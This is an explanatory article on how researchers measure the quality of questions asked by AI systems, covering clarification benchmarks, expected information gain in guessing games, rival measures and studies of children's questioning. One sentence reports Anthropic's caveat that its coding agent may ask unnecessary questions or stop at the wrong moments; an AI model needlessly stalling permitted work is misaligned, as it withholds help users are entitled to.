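# Measuring the quality of questions asked by AI systems

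## What is measured when a model asks a question

AI systems built on language models, such as chat assistants and coding agents, sometimes ask questions to get information they need from someone else. A chat assistant may ask a user what a request means, a medical system may ask a patient about symptoms before offering a diagnosis, and a model playing a guessing game may ask yes-or-no questions to find out what the other player has in mind. Researchers have built tests of how well models obtain this information, but their definitions of a good question differ considerably.

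A user who asks a model to "recommend a laptop" probably has a budget and a purpose in mind but has stated neither, so a model that answers without asking has to guess both. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and reports that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. The models tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the larger models did not clearly do better than the small ones.

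Question quality is easier to measure in guessing games such as twenty questions, where one player thinks of an animal and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Both players know what the questions are for, the possible animals form a list, and nobody can dispute whether the guess was right. These features also make the game rather unlike most conversation.

In everyday use, models ask questions for more varied reasons than either example suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops to consult its user. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. Claude itself classified the stops, and Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary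 questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Each reading has a complete answer, and the user only has to say which film they mean.

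A request is underspecified when its meaning is clear but it lacks facts that the answer depends on. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a problem in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must work out how many she has now. The problem has only one reading, but nobody can solve it without knowing how many eggs she started with. Li and colleagues distinguish underspecification from ambiguity by when each arises. Ambiguity arises while the solver turns the words into a problem, because the words fit more than one problem. Underspecification arises afterwards, when the solver has a single problem (eggs now = eggs at the start − 1) but one of its values is missing.

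Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that underspecification is harder to notice than ambiguity, because the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, while nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing. A model can then assume a value for the missing fact and answer confidently. This is plausible, but ambiguity can also be hard to notice. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that knows only the 2016 film has one answer to the question about the snake and no second reading to ask about.

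Real requests are often both ambiguous and missing information. "Help me work on this article" leaves open whether the user wants a summary or a translation, and if it is a summary, how long it should be and what it should stress. The terms for these faults are not settled. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" for both and "missingness" for the lack of facts. It tested agents on 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were made ambiguous or missing. Over 20,160 runs, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. Agents that asked for clarification received no reply, so the result shows how much these faults reduce success, not how good the agents' questions were.

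### The parts of a test

Every test of question asking needs an asker, which is the model under study, and something hidden for it to find. This can be a target, such as an animal or a diagnosis, or an intent, meaning what a user really wants. Most tests also have an answerer that knows the target or intent and replies to the asker's questions. A scorer then compares what happened with the target or intent.

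*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) uses three models as asker, answerer and scorer. The asker receives a vague business query, such as "What is the forecast?" The answerer has the full version, which asks for the sales forecast for one product at one warehouse for the next month. The asker questions the answerer, then writes down what it believes the user wanted. The scorer reads the exchange alongside the full version and gives separate marks for the questions, the efficiency of the dialogue and how well the final query matches the full one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled all three roles, so the model under test also simulated the user and scored the results.

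In other tests, the answerer may be a person, a short program that looks up values, or a simulated user, which is a model told to answer as a user with a particular hidden intent would. QuestBench has no answerer, because the test ends once the asker has chosen its question.

Researchers usually create the hidden part by removing details from a complete request. Zhang and colleagues, for example, start with a request to summarize an article in five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications, and remove details until only "Help me work on this article" remains. They then know exactly what is missing, and the scorer can check whether the asker recovered it. The method is somewhat artificial, because a user who writes a vague request may not have a complete one in mind.

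### Eight animals and three bits

The hypothesis space is the set of possibilities that the asker has not yet ruled out at a given point in a game or conversation, with a probability for each. Suppose the answerer secretly picks one of eight animals at random: dog, cat, horse, cow, eagle, penguin, salmon or shark. Each animal then has a probability of 1/8.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a hypothesis space, measured in bits. Its formula is

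H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. For one animal, log₂(1/8) is −3, so its term is 1/8 × 3 bits once the minus sign has done its work. Eight such terms add up to 3 bits.

One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, so removing 3 bits takes three halvings of the possibilities. "Does it have four legs?" separates the dog, cat, horse and cow from the other four animals. Either answer leaves four animals and 2 bits of entropy. If the answer is yes, "Does it have hooves?" separates the horse and cow from the dog and cat and leaves 1 bit. If the answer to that is no, "Does it bark?" distinguishes the dog from the cat and reduces the entropy to zero.

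Entropy depends on the probabilities as well as the number of animals. If the asker knows that this answerer picks the dog half the time and divides the other half evenly among the other seven animals, the entropy before any question is about 2.4 bits, even with eight animals still on the list. The figure therefore reflects what the asker has reason to believe, so two askers with different beliefs would compute different values for the same game.

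Researchers apply the same idea to requests by treating the user's possible intents as the hypotheses. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimate the entropy over these intents and use it to decide when a question is worth asking. For a request like the one about the laptop, someone has to list the possible intents first, whereas the rules of a game already supply the hypotheses.

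### A question, a dialogue or a policy

A scorer can judge a single question, as QuestBench does. It gives the model a problem with one missing fact and a list of possible questions, and the model has to pick one that would make the problem solvable. In the problem about Janet, the model should pick "How many eggs did she have?" rather than "How many did she eat?", which the problem already answers. The leading models of early 2025 chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school mathematics but less than half the time on logic and planning problems.

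A scorer can also evaluate a whole dialogue. Zhang and colleagues count how many hidden pieces of information the asker recovers per turn. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the entire exchange a single score. The model gets 1 point if it settles on the user's true intent and loses a little for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it writes. It also loses points for faults such as continuing to ask questions after the intent is clear.

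Another thing to measure is the model's policy of when to ask, which covers its choice between asking and answering at each turn, including the choice to stop. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, advises them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For example, the model should ask a question or two when a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, since a generic card would hardly help. If a user wants to know the popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list the ones in New York State and offer to correct the guess if the user meant another Rochester.

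A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. For example, an asker might open the animal game with "Does it have four legs?", hear yes, and go on to ask about feathers, fins and wings. Its first question is excellent, but the dialogue is poor. Another asker might word every question well but never ask one when it matters. Models seem prone to this second fault. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they can often tell that a query is ambiguous when a researcher asks them to judge it, but in ordinary use they rarely ask the user about it. A test of single questions would miss this, because it begins after somebody has decided that the model should ask. Choosing when to ask can also improve results. When Zhang and Choi let a system ask about only 10% of its examples, choosing those examples by estimated uncertainty produced twice the gain of choosing them at random.

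### Why the final answer is a poor measure of asking

The obvious way to score a model that asks questions is to check whether it reaches the right answer. Many tests do this, including MediQ, a medical benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) by Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024). The model plays a doctor's assistant. It starts with a patient's age, gender and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question, for example about the best treatment. It may then question a simulated patient, who answers from a full medical record. Li and colleagues say the quality of medical questions is not easy to measure, and they use the accuracy of the final choice and the number of questions as stand-ins.

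However, a model can often choose correctly without asking anything. Huang and colleagues, who created the MT-InfoSeek benchmark, gave the MediQ cases to Qwen3-30B and did not let it ask questions. It was still right in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, using only the incomplete opening information.

| Set of cases | Right from the opening information | Right from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (skin conditions) | 69% | 91% |
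| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

Much of a model's score evidently comes from medical knowledge and the list of options. A model that has the whole record scores only 22 to 28 percentage points higher than one that learns nothing, so even perfect questions could hardly raise the score by more than that. A model that scores 65% on MedQA after asking questions may look moderately competent even though its questions contributed very little.

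Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the asker learned. In the original MediQ experiments, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered 45.6% of the MedQA cases correctly from the opening information alone, but only 42.2% when it could also ask questions. Li and colleagues traced part of the loss to how the model handled the transcript, which contained useful facts from the patient that the model failed to use. When they deleted its repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as an ordinary paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, passing the score without questions.

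Researchers have found several ways to separate asking from answering. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask clinical questions and tests them on MediQ. In these tests, one fixed model decides when to stop asking and what to answer, and only the model that writes the questions changes. Huang and colleagues do the reverse, giving several models the same finished dialogue from a game of twenty questions and asking each to name the target. The stronger models name it more reliably, so some wrong answers come from poor reasoning rather than poor questions.

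MT-InfoSeek also measures what Huang and colleagues call final sufficiency, which is whether the information a model has collected determines the right answer, regardless of the answer it gives. A model that learns that the hidden animal has four legs, has no hooves and barks has enough information even if it then says "cat", while a model that correctly guesses "dog" after the first reply does not. To make lucky guesses less useful, the benchmark also repeats each problem with every possible hidden target, so a model that always said "dog" in the animal game would be right once in eight.

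### Five views of a good question

Some researchers judge a question by how much uncertainty it removes, measured as expected information gain, the average drop in entropy that the question will bring. Psychologists who study how children play guessing games have looked instead at whether a question fits a sound search strategy. Others judge a question by whether its answer leads the asker to act better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes this approach with coding agents, linking the information they ask for to whether they complete the task. In QuestBench and MT-InfoSeek, a good question obtains a fact on which the right answer depends. Researchers can also have people or another language model rate the questions, as in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025).

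## Judging a question by the uncertainty it removes

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the asker's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after an answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

The measure has several advantages. It depends on the question and not on which answer happens to come back. It is never negative, and it is zero only when no answer could change what the asker believes. It is also directly related to the length of a game, because a yes-or-no answer removes at most 1 bit on average. An asker that starts with 3 bits of uncertainty therefore needs at least three such questions on average to be sure of the target.

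### From communication to human inquiry

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure the information in messages sent over a communication channel. The statistician Dennis Lindley applied it to scientific experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). An experimenter starts with some beliefs about an unknown quantity and revises them when the results come in. Lindley measured the value of an experiment by how much it reduces the entropy of those beliefs on average. He intended this measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision.

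Psychologists came to the idea later, partly because of a puzzle about four cards. In 1966 Peter Wason showed people cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and asked which ones they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct choices are the A and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people chose the A, many chose the 2 and few chose the 7, which looked like a failure of reasoning.

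Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reanalysed the task in 1994. They assumed that people wanted to know whether the rule held or the letters and numbers were unrelated. They also assumed that people expected vowels and even numbers to be rare. Under those assumptions, turning over the 2 has a higher EIG than turning over the 7, so the popular choice is sensible.

*Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018) reviews this and many later applications. Researchers have used EIG to explain where people look when they search a scene, how preschoolers test a new toy and what people ask in twenty questions. EIG has become one of the most common standards for judging how good a person's question is.

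### Working out the gain

The formula is

EIG = H − Σ P(a) Hₐ

where H is the entropy now, P(a) is the probability of answer a, Hₐ is the entropy that would remain after that answer, and the sum runs over all the possible answers.

In the game with eight equally likely animals, "Does it have four legs?" lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 2 either way, so its EIG is 1 bit. "Is it the dog?" has a 1/8 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of a no, which leaves seven animals and 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the EIG is only 0.54 bits. "Is it an animal?" is redundant because the answer is certain to be yes, so all 3 bits remain and its EIG is 0.

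When the answerer is reliable, the EIG can be computed more simply, as the entropy of the answer. The asker's uncertainty about the animal and the answer together is H, because the animal determines the answer. This total also equals the uncertainty about the answer plus the average uncertainty about the animal that remains once the answer is known. The EIG is H minus that average, so it equals the entropy of the answer. Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018), in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, prove this for questions with any number of answers, whether or not the hypotheses are equally likely.

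For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability of a yes and write

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

for the entropy of the answer. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 1/2 and falls away equally on both sides. An asker can therefore rank questions without computing any logarithms, by choosing whichever one comes closest to an even split. Nelson and colleagues call this the split-half heuristic.

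The split has to be even in probability, which doesn't always mean splitting the list in half. If the answerer picks the dog half the time, as in the earlier example, "Is it the dog?" has an EIG of 1 bit. "Does it have four legs?" has a 71% chance of a yes and an EIG of 0.86 bits, so the direct guess is now the better question, even though the list of animals is the same.

The 1-bit limit applies only to yes-or-no questions. With equally likely animals, "Is it a mammal, a bird or a fish?" has an EIG of 1.5 bits, and "What is it?" has an EIG of 3 bits and ends the game. EIG doesn't penalize asking for the full answer outright, so askers can be compared fairly only if they face the same limits on what they may ask. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) allows only yes-or-no replies in its version of the game Battleship, so that a player can't simply ask for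 the coordinates of every ship.

### When the answerer makes mistakes

An answerer may misread the board or misunderstand the question. Grand and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the answerer gives the wrong reply with probability e. The formula becomes

EIG = h(e + (1 − 2e)p) − h(e)

where p is still the probability that the true answer is yes. The expression in the first bracket is the probability that the asker will hear a yes, either because yes is true and the answerer is right or because no is true and the answerer is wrong. The first term is therefore the uncertainty about the reply. Some of that uncertainty comes only from the answerer's mistakes and has nothing to do with the target, so the formula subtracts it as h(e).

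If one reply in ten is wrong (e = 0.1), h(e) is 0.469 bits. An even split still makes the reply as uncertain as possible, at 1 bit, but the EIG is now 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The errors remove almost half of the information that the best possible question could provide.

| Question about the eight animals | Split | EIG, reliable answerer | EIG, wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have four legs? | 4 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
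| Does it have hooves? | 2 / 6 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Is it the dog? | 1 / 7 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Is it an animal? | 8 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit matters in practice because people sometimes answer incorrectly. In the games between people that Grand and colleagues recorded, replies matched the agreed correct answers 92.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the highest possible EIG for a yes-or-no question is about 0.62 bits.

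Mistakes also change the value of repeating a question. With a reliable answerer, asking "Does it have four legs?" twice is pointless. With e at 0.1, the asker is only 90% sure after the first yes, and asking again has an EIG of 0.21 bits. This figure assumes that the answerer's mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply to someone who believes that penguins have four legs and will make the same mistake every time.

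As a simplification, the formula uses the same error rate for every question. Grand and colleagues found that language models answered much less accurately when a question depended on earlier turns of the game. When error rates vary, a question's wording can matter more than how evenly it splits the possibilities. A question with an even split and a 20% error rate has an EIG of 0.28 bits, while a plainer question with a 2-to-6 split and a 5% error rate has an EIG of 0.56 bits.

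### Expected, realised and normalised gain

Realised information gain is the drop in entropy from the actual answer. For the opening question "Is it the dog?", the realised gain is 3 bits if the answer is yes and 0.19 bits if it is no. "Does it have four legs?" always gains exactly 1 bit, so a lucky guess of the dog scores three times as much despite being the worse question. Averaging the guess's realised gain over every possible target removes the effect of luck and gives its EIG of 0.54 bits.

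Realised gain can be negative. When the answerer favours the dog, the entropy starts at 2.40 bits. If the asker guesses the dog and the answer is no, seven equally likely animals remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. The realised gain is −0.40 bits, even though ruling out the leading candidate is useful.

Coenen and colleagues discuss such cases and compare realised gain with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an answer moves the asker's beliefs and is never negative. The two measures can differ for a particular answer, but their expected values over all the possible answers to a question are equal, so ranking questions by expected value gives the same order with either measure.

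A different problem arises when researchers add up realised gain over a whole game. Write H₀ for the entropy at the start and H₁, H₂ and so on for the entropy after each turn. The total gain after T turns is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ) = H₀ − Hₜ, with t = T

because every entropy in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If each answer eliminates exactly the animals it rules out, an asker who wins the game finishes with an entropy of zero. The total is then H₀, however good or bad the questions were.

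An asker who halves a list of eight animals three times gains 1 bit each turn. An asker who names one animal at a time and succeeds on the fifth guess gains 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.32 and 2 bits. Both gain 3 bits in total, so their average gain per turn is 3 divided by the number of turns, or 1 bit for halving and 0.6 bits for guessing. A benchmark that reports both the average realised gain per turn and the number of turns needed to win is therefore mostly reporting the same result twice. The gain adds information when games start with different amounts of entropy or when the asker loses. An asker who runs out of turns with two animals left has gained 2 bits, which a count of wins would not show.

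Normalised EIG divides a question's EIG by the highest EIG possible at that point. It runs from 0 to 1 and makes it easier to compare situations with different limits. Grand and colleagues use a version that divides by the ceiling set by the answerer's error rate. With an error rate e of 0.1, a question with an EIG of 0.5 bits reaches only half of a 1-bit limit but 94% of this ceiling. Their best method for choosing questions reached 94.2% of the ceiling.

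The score depends on which maximum the researcher divides by. When three equally likely animals remain, the best available question separates one from the other two and has an EIG of 0.92 bits. An asker who chooses it scores 0.92 if the researcher divides by the general limit of 1 bit, and 1 if the researcher divides by the EIG of the best available question.

### One step or several

An asker who always chooses the question with the highest EIG looks only one step ahead. This can be a mistake, because a question also affects which questions will be useful afterwards.

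Nelson and colleagues construct a game with eight equally likely characters, in which the asker may only ask about one of seven listed features or name a character. One feature splits the characters 4/4 and has the highest expected information gain (EIG), but after either answer the best remaining question splits the four characters 3/1. Starting with this feature takes 3.25 questions on average. Another feature splits the characters 3/5 and has a slightly lower EIG of 0.95 bits, but it leaves better questions for later. Starting with it reduces the average to 3.125 questions, the lowest possible for this game.

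The difference is small here but could be larger elsewhere. According to computer science results that Nelson and colleagues cite, one-step choice needs on average at most ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where n is the number of hypotheses. That guarantee is weak, since it allows about three times as many questions even with eight hypotheses. But the best plan is very hard to find. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of hypotheses and questions grows.

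One reply to this objection is that the problem comes from the short list of permitted questions. Eight characters can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and the game allows only 11 of them. If the asker could choose any division, one-step choice would be optimal and three questions would always be enough. A language model can ask "Is it the dog, the horse, the eagle or the shark?", so it is closer to having that free choice, if the answerer accepts such questions.

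It also helps to compute EIG over the whole game, not just for the opening question. Suppose a researcher plays the game once with each of the eight characters as the target and averages the EIG of every question asked. Each game removes 3 bits, so the average is 3 divided by the mean number of questions. This gives 0.92 bits for the one-step asker and 0.96 for the best plan. The best plan therefore also has the higher average EIG, even though its first question has a slightly lower EIG.

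People find this kind of planning hard. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) describes an experiment by Meier and Blair in which the question with the highest immediate gain was not the best one to start with. Participants learned to start with the better question, but many needed dozens or hundreds of trials to do so consistently.

### Rival measures

Probability gain is an alternative to entropy for measuring what a question achieves. It is the increase in the asker's chance of being right if it guesses the most likely hypothesis immediately after the answer. In the animal game, the chance of a correct guess is 1/8 at the start and 1/4 after "Does it have four legs?" It is also 1/4 on average after "Is it the dog?", because the asker is certain one time in eight and otherwise has a 1/7 chance. Nelson and colleagues prove that when n equally likely hypotheses remain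 and the answers are reliable, every non-redundant yes-or-no question has a probability gain of exactly 1/n.

This is correct for an asker who gets only one question. With two questions, even splits work better. After two well-chosen halvings, the asker can name the animal with probability 1/2, compared with 3/8 after two direct guesses. EIG scores the even split higher from the first question, so it is the more useful measure when more questions will follow.

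In other situations, a different question scores highest on each measure. Meder and colleagues give the example of a creature that has a 70% chance of belonging to species A and a 30% chance of belonging to species B. The asker may look at its eye or its claw before naming the species.

| What the asker sees | How often | Chance of species A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of eye | 11% | 19% |
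| Second kind of eye | 89% | 76% |
| First kind of claw | 57% | 51% |
| Second kind of claw | 43% | 95% |

The claw has an EIG of 0.19 bits and the eye 0.10. But species A remains the best guess whatever the claw looks like, so looking at it leaves the asker right 70% of the time, as before. Looking at the eye sometimes changes the best guess to species B, which raises accuracy to 77%. An asker who must answer immediately should look at the eye, even though the claw removes more uncertainty.

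Disagreements like this are common when the probabilities are uneven. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compared several measures on randomly generated problems in which the asker had to tell two kinds of creature apart. At least two of the measures disagreed in 7% of problems with two possible questions to rank, and in more than 99% of problems with fifteen.

Bayesian diagnosticity, which many earlier psychologists had used, was plainly one of the worse measures. It depends on how many times more likely an answer is under one hypothesis than under the other, so it is infinite for any question that has even a tiny chance of ruling a hypothesis out. In one of Nelson's cases, one question identified the creature with 99.99% accuracy, while another had a 7 in 100,000 chance of identifying it with certainty and was otherwise almost useless. The second question had infinite diagnosticity,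 but EIG and probability gain were both higher for the first. Nelson found that these two measures disagreed with each other much less severely than either did with diagnosticity.

Nelson then asked 151 students to rank a set of questions on which the measures differed. Information gain exactly matched the rankings of 32% of the students, probability gain matched those of 27%, and diagnosticity matched none. Later work has not clearly favored one measure either. Coenen and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which probability gain predicted people's choices better than EIG did, but it covered only one kind of classification task.

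An asker can appear to be making a mistake under one measure but not another. In a 1988 study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, people gave positive ratings to medical tests that could not change the best diagnosis. The researchers called this "information bias" because the tests had zero probability gain. Nelson recalculated the tests' value and found that several reduced uncertainty, so most of the bias disappears when the tests are judged by information gain.

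Another definition of entropy, Hartley entropy, counts only how many hypotheses remain possible and ignores their probabilities, so a question has value only if some answer could rule out a hypothesis entirely. Neither the eye nor the claw question in the example above could do this, so both would score zero. Meder and colleagues show that Shannon entropy, Hartley entropy and the error rate behind probability gain belong to one mathematical family with two adjustable parameters. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) points out that statisticians have not settled on one measure either.

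The choice of measure matters less in guessing games. When the hypotheses are equally likely and the answers are reliable, several of these measures rank yes-or-no questions by how evenly the questions split the hypotheses, as EIG does. The disagreements become serious in diagnosis and similar tasks, where some hypotheses are much more likely than others and the evidence is uncertain.

### What the calculation assumes

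To compute EIG, a researcher has to specify the hypotheses, their probabilities, the available questions and the probability of each answer. Coenen and colleagues argue that the results often depend heavily on these choices. In the card experiment, the popular choice is sensible only if people think that vowels and even numbers are rare. In a study of how people work out causes, EIG predicted their choices well only after the researchers had limited the hypotheses to a small set. A researcher with enough freedom to adjust such assumptions could make almost any question look good.

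The objection is fair, but researchers can test the assumptions separately. Oaksford and colleagues did this in 1997 by telling participants that both features in the rule were common. EIG then favours looking for counterexamples, and participants did so more often. A benchmark for AI models can avoid much of the problem by stating the hypotheses and their probabilities in advance, as the rules of a game do. This is harder for a question such as "Where's a good place to eat?", which people ask without a list of restaurants in mind, so estimating EIG in open conversation requires other methods.

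EIG also gives no guidance on how to come up with a question. Coenen and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Rothe, Lake and Gureckis in which people saw partly uncovered Battleship boards and could ask almost anything that had a one-word answer. They rarely thought of a question with an EIG close to the best available. When other participants chose from a list of questions that people had written, their choices followed EIG closely. Grand and colleagues similarly have a language model propose several questions, then use a separate program to estimate the EIG of each and select the question with the highest EIG.

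## Judging a question by its strategy: studies of children

Psychologists who study children have paid more attention to how askers come up with their questions, which expected information gain (EIG) doesn't explain. They treat the kind of question a child asks as evidence of the child's strategy for finding the answer.

### Two types of question

The approach comes from *On Asking Questions* (1966), by the psychologists Mosher and Hornsby. They played twenty questions with children, using a fixed set of objects, and sorted the children's questions into two types. A constraint-seeking question asks about a feature that several hypotheses share, such as "Does it have four legs?" A hypothesis-scanning question tests a single hypothesis, such as "Is it the dog?"

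Mosher and Hornsby also tried a harder game that didn't come with a set of possible answers. They told children aged 6 to 11 that a man's car had gone off the road and hit a tree, and the children had to find out why. (The car had skidded on a wet curve.) Younger children tended to guess particular causes, such as an animal running across the road. Older children more often began with a broad question, such as whether the weather had anything to do with it. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015), in *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, quote one child's account of the method: "I group them smaller and smaller till I get to the point."

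Constraint-seeking questions usually gain more information. The one about four legs does, for example, when the eight animals are equally likely. But these questions are also harder to ask, because the asker has to notice a feature that some of the animals share, work out which animals have it and put it into words. Mosher and Hornsby called this effort "cognitive work".

### How questions change with age

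Children ask more constraint-seeking questions as they get older. In a 1982 study by Herwig, preschoolers asked none, but such questions made up about 10% of first graders' questions and 17% of second graders'. *Effects of explanation on children's question asking* (Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo, 2019) cites Herwig's figures for the school children and adds that constraint-seeking questions predominate by age 10.

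However, the age at which this change happens seems to depend on the game. In one of Ruggeri and Lombrozo's studies, only 20% of the questions from fifth graders (10 years old on average) were constraint-seeking. Legare and colleagues found in 2013 that even 4-year-olds asked mostly informative questions about features in a game that allowed a direct guess only at the end. Preschoolers may therefore guess because the rules allow it, and not because they can't think of other questions.

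The way a game describes its objects also affects the questions people ask. In 2015 Ruggeri and Feufel gave children and adults 20 cards with names on them. Participants who saw general names such as "dog" asked more constraint-seeking questions than those who saw specific names such as "Dalmatian". This fits the usual explanation of the age trend, that older children are better at finding features by which to group things.

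### When a guess is the better question

Constraint-seeking questions lose their advantage when one hypothesis is much more likely than the others. In the earlier example where the answerer picks the dog half the time, guessing the dog gains 1 bit of information, compared with 0.86 for asking about four legs. An asker who starts with the guess and then asks the best possible questions needs 2.43 questions in total, on average, to be sure of the animal, compared with 2.64 for one who starts with the legs.

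The guess would still be the better question if the dog were slightly less likely. If the dog's probability is d and the other animals share the rest equally, the answer to the question about legs is yes with probability (3 + 4d)/7. The guess splits the probability more evenly than the question about legs when d is above 4/11, or about 36%. When d is above 6/13, or about 46%, no yes-or-no question has a higher EIG than the guess.

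Ruggeri and Lombrozo tested whether people adjust their questions to such differences. Their two studies involved 287 children aged 7 to 11 and 160 young adults aged 17 and 18, all from schools in Livorno, Italy. In the first study, 104 of the children and 70 of the young adults saw ten cards, each giving a possible reason why a man was late for work. Some participants learned that all ten reasons were equally likely. For the others, the cards showed how often each reason applied. Out of 40 late arrivals, two reasons accounted for 10 each, another four accounted for 4 each, and the remaining four accounted for 1 each.

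When all the reasons are equally likely, a direct guess has an EIG of only 0.47 bits, while even a constraint-seeking question that covers just two cards has 0.72. When some reasons are more common than others, guessing one of the two common ones has an EIG of 0.81 bits, while asking whether someone robbed the man, which covers two rare reasons, has only 0.29. The constraint-seeking question "Did he forget something?" is still the best, because it covers both common reasons and has an EIG of 1 bit. But guessing gives up less information than before, and it has a one-in-four chance of winning immediately.

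The table shows what share of the questions were constraint-seeking.

| Age | Reasons equally likely | Some reasons more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 32% | 15% |
| 9 to 11 | 27% | 12% |
| 17 to 18 | 59% | 44% |

All three age groups asked more constraint-seeking questions when a guess was least likely to be correct, and the size of the change did not differ reliably with age. In the youngest group alone, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Young adults also guessed more sensibly than children. When some reasons were more common than others, 88% of the young adults who opened with a guess picked one of the two common reasons, compared with fewer than half of the children who did so.

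In the second study, 183 children and 90 young adults had to find out, without cards, why a man, a boy or an alien was late. The full answer was a chain of three causes. In the likely version, the character was stuck in a traffic jam caused by an accident, which happened because a driver had run a red light. In the unlikely version, the character was waiting for a plumber because a broken pipe had flooded the house. 105 participants gave up, including 70 of the 96 youngest. Among those who finished, the constraint-seeking share was 5% for the youngest group, 16% for the older children and 30% for the young adults. It was also higher when the answer was unlikely (33%) than when it was likely (15%).

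Participants also changed their approach during the game. After a direct guess that got a no, 20% of their next questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 6% after a yes. Ruggeri and Lombrozo suggest that people may follow a simple rule: they test an explanation if it seems sufficiently more likely than the rest, and otherwise ask about a feature. Each failed guess removes a likely explanation and leaves the others closer in likelihood, so people following this rule would ask more constraint-seeking questions as their guesses fail.

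Constraint-seeking questions did not always shorten the game. In the second study, people who asked a larger share of them needed somewhat fewer questions when the answer was unlikely (a correlation of −0.26), but not when it was likely. In the first study, the young adults' share was more than twice the children's, but the young adults did not finish in reliably fewer questions. This is a serious problem for scoring questions by their type.

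### Choosing a good question and producing one

A child who asks poor questions may be unable to recognise a good one, or may recognise it but be unable to think of it. In *Why Is Toma Late to School Again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu (2017) separated these possibilities by giving 5-year-olds questions to judge. The children saw a storybook about Toma, a monster who is often late for school, in which each page showed one late day and the reason for it. Toma is then late again, and two friends each ask a question to find out why. One asks a constraint-seeking question, such as "Were you late because you could not find something?", and the other makes a direct guess. The child has to say which friend will find out first.

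The probability of each reason is based on how often it occurred on past days. If Toma woke up late on five of eight days, that reason has a probability of 5/8. The researchers varied these frequencies across three experiments, with 60, 54 and 54 children.

| Toma's late days | Constraint-seeking question | Direct guess | Children who chose the question with the higher EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days, 6 reasons | covers 3 days, 1.00 bit | covers 1 day, 0.65 bits | 70% |
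| 8 days, 5 for one reason | covers 2 days, 0.81 bits | covers 5 days, 0.95 bits | 73% |
| 8 days, 5 for one reason | covers 6 days, 0.81 bits | covers 5 days, 0.95 bits | 70% |
| 10 days, 3 for one reason | covers 4 days, 0.97 bits | covers 3 days, 0.88 bits | 72% |

Most children chose the more informative question, whether it was a constraint-seeking question or a guess. Neither a preference for the question more likely to get a yes nor a preference for the one naming the most common reason would explain all their choices. When the constraint-seeking question covered six of eight days, it was more likely to get a yes, but most children chose the guess. In the ten-day story, most children chose the constraint-seeking question even though the guess named the most common reason.

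A mixture of the two shortcuts doesn't explain the results either. A child who always follows one shortcut gets one of those two stories right and the other wrong, and a child who picks at random is right half the time. In any mixture of such children, the success rates for the two stories would add up to about 100%, but the actual rates add up to 142%.

The results are also relevant to the choice between EIG and probability gain, which measures the improvement in the asker's best immediate guess. The two questions have equal probability gain in all four rows of the table, so probability gain predicts no preference between them, although Ruggeri and colleagues write that it would have made the same predictions as EIG. It makes sense that probability gain does not distinguish between the two questions, because the race allows more questions and the aim is to finish early rather than to be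 right after one answer.

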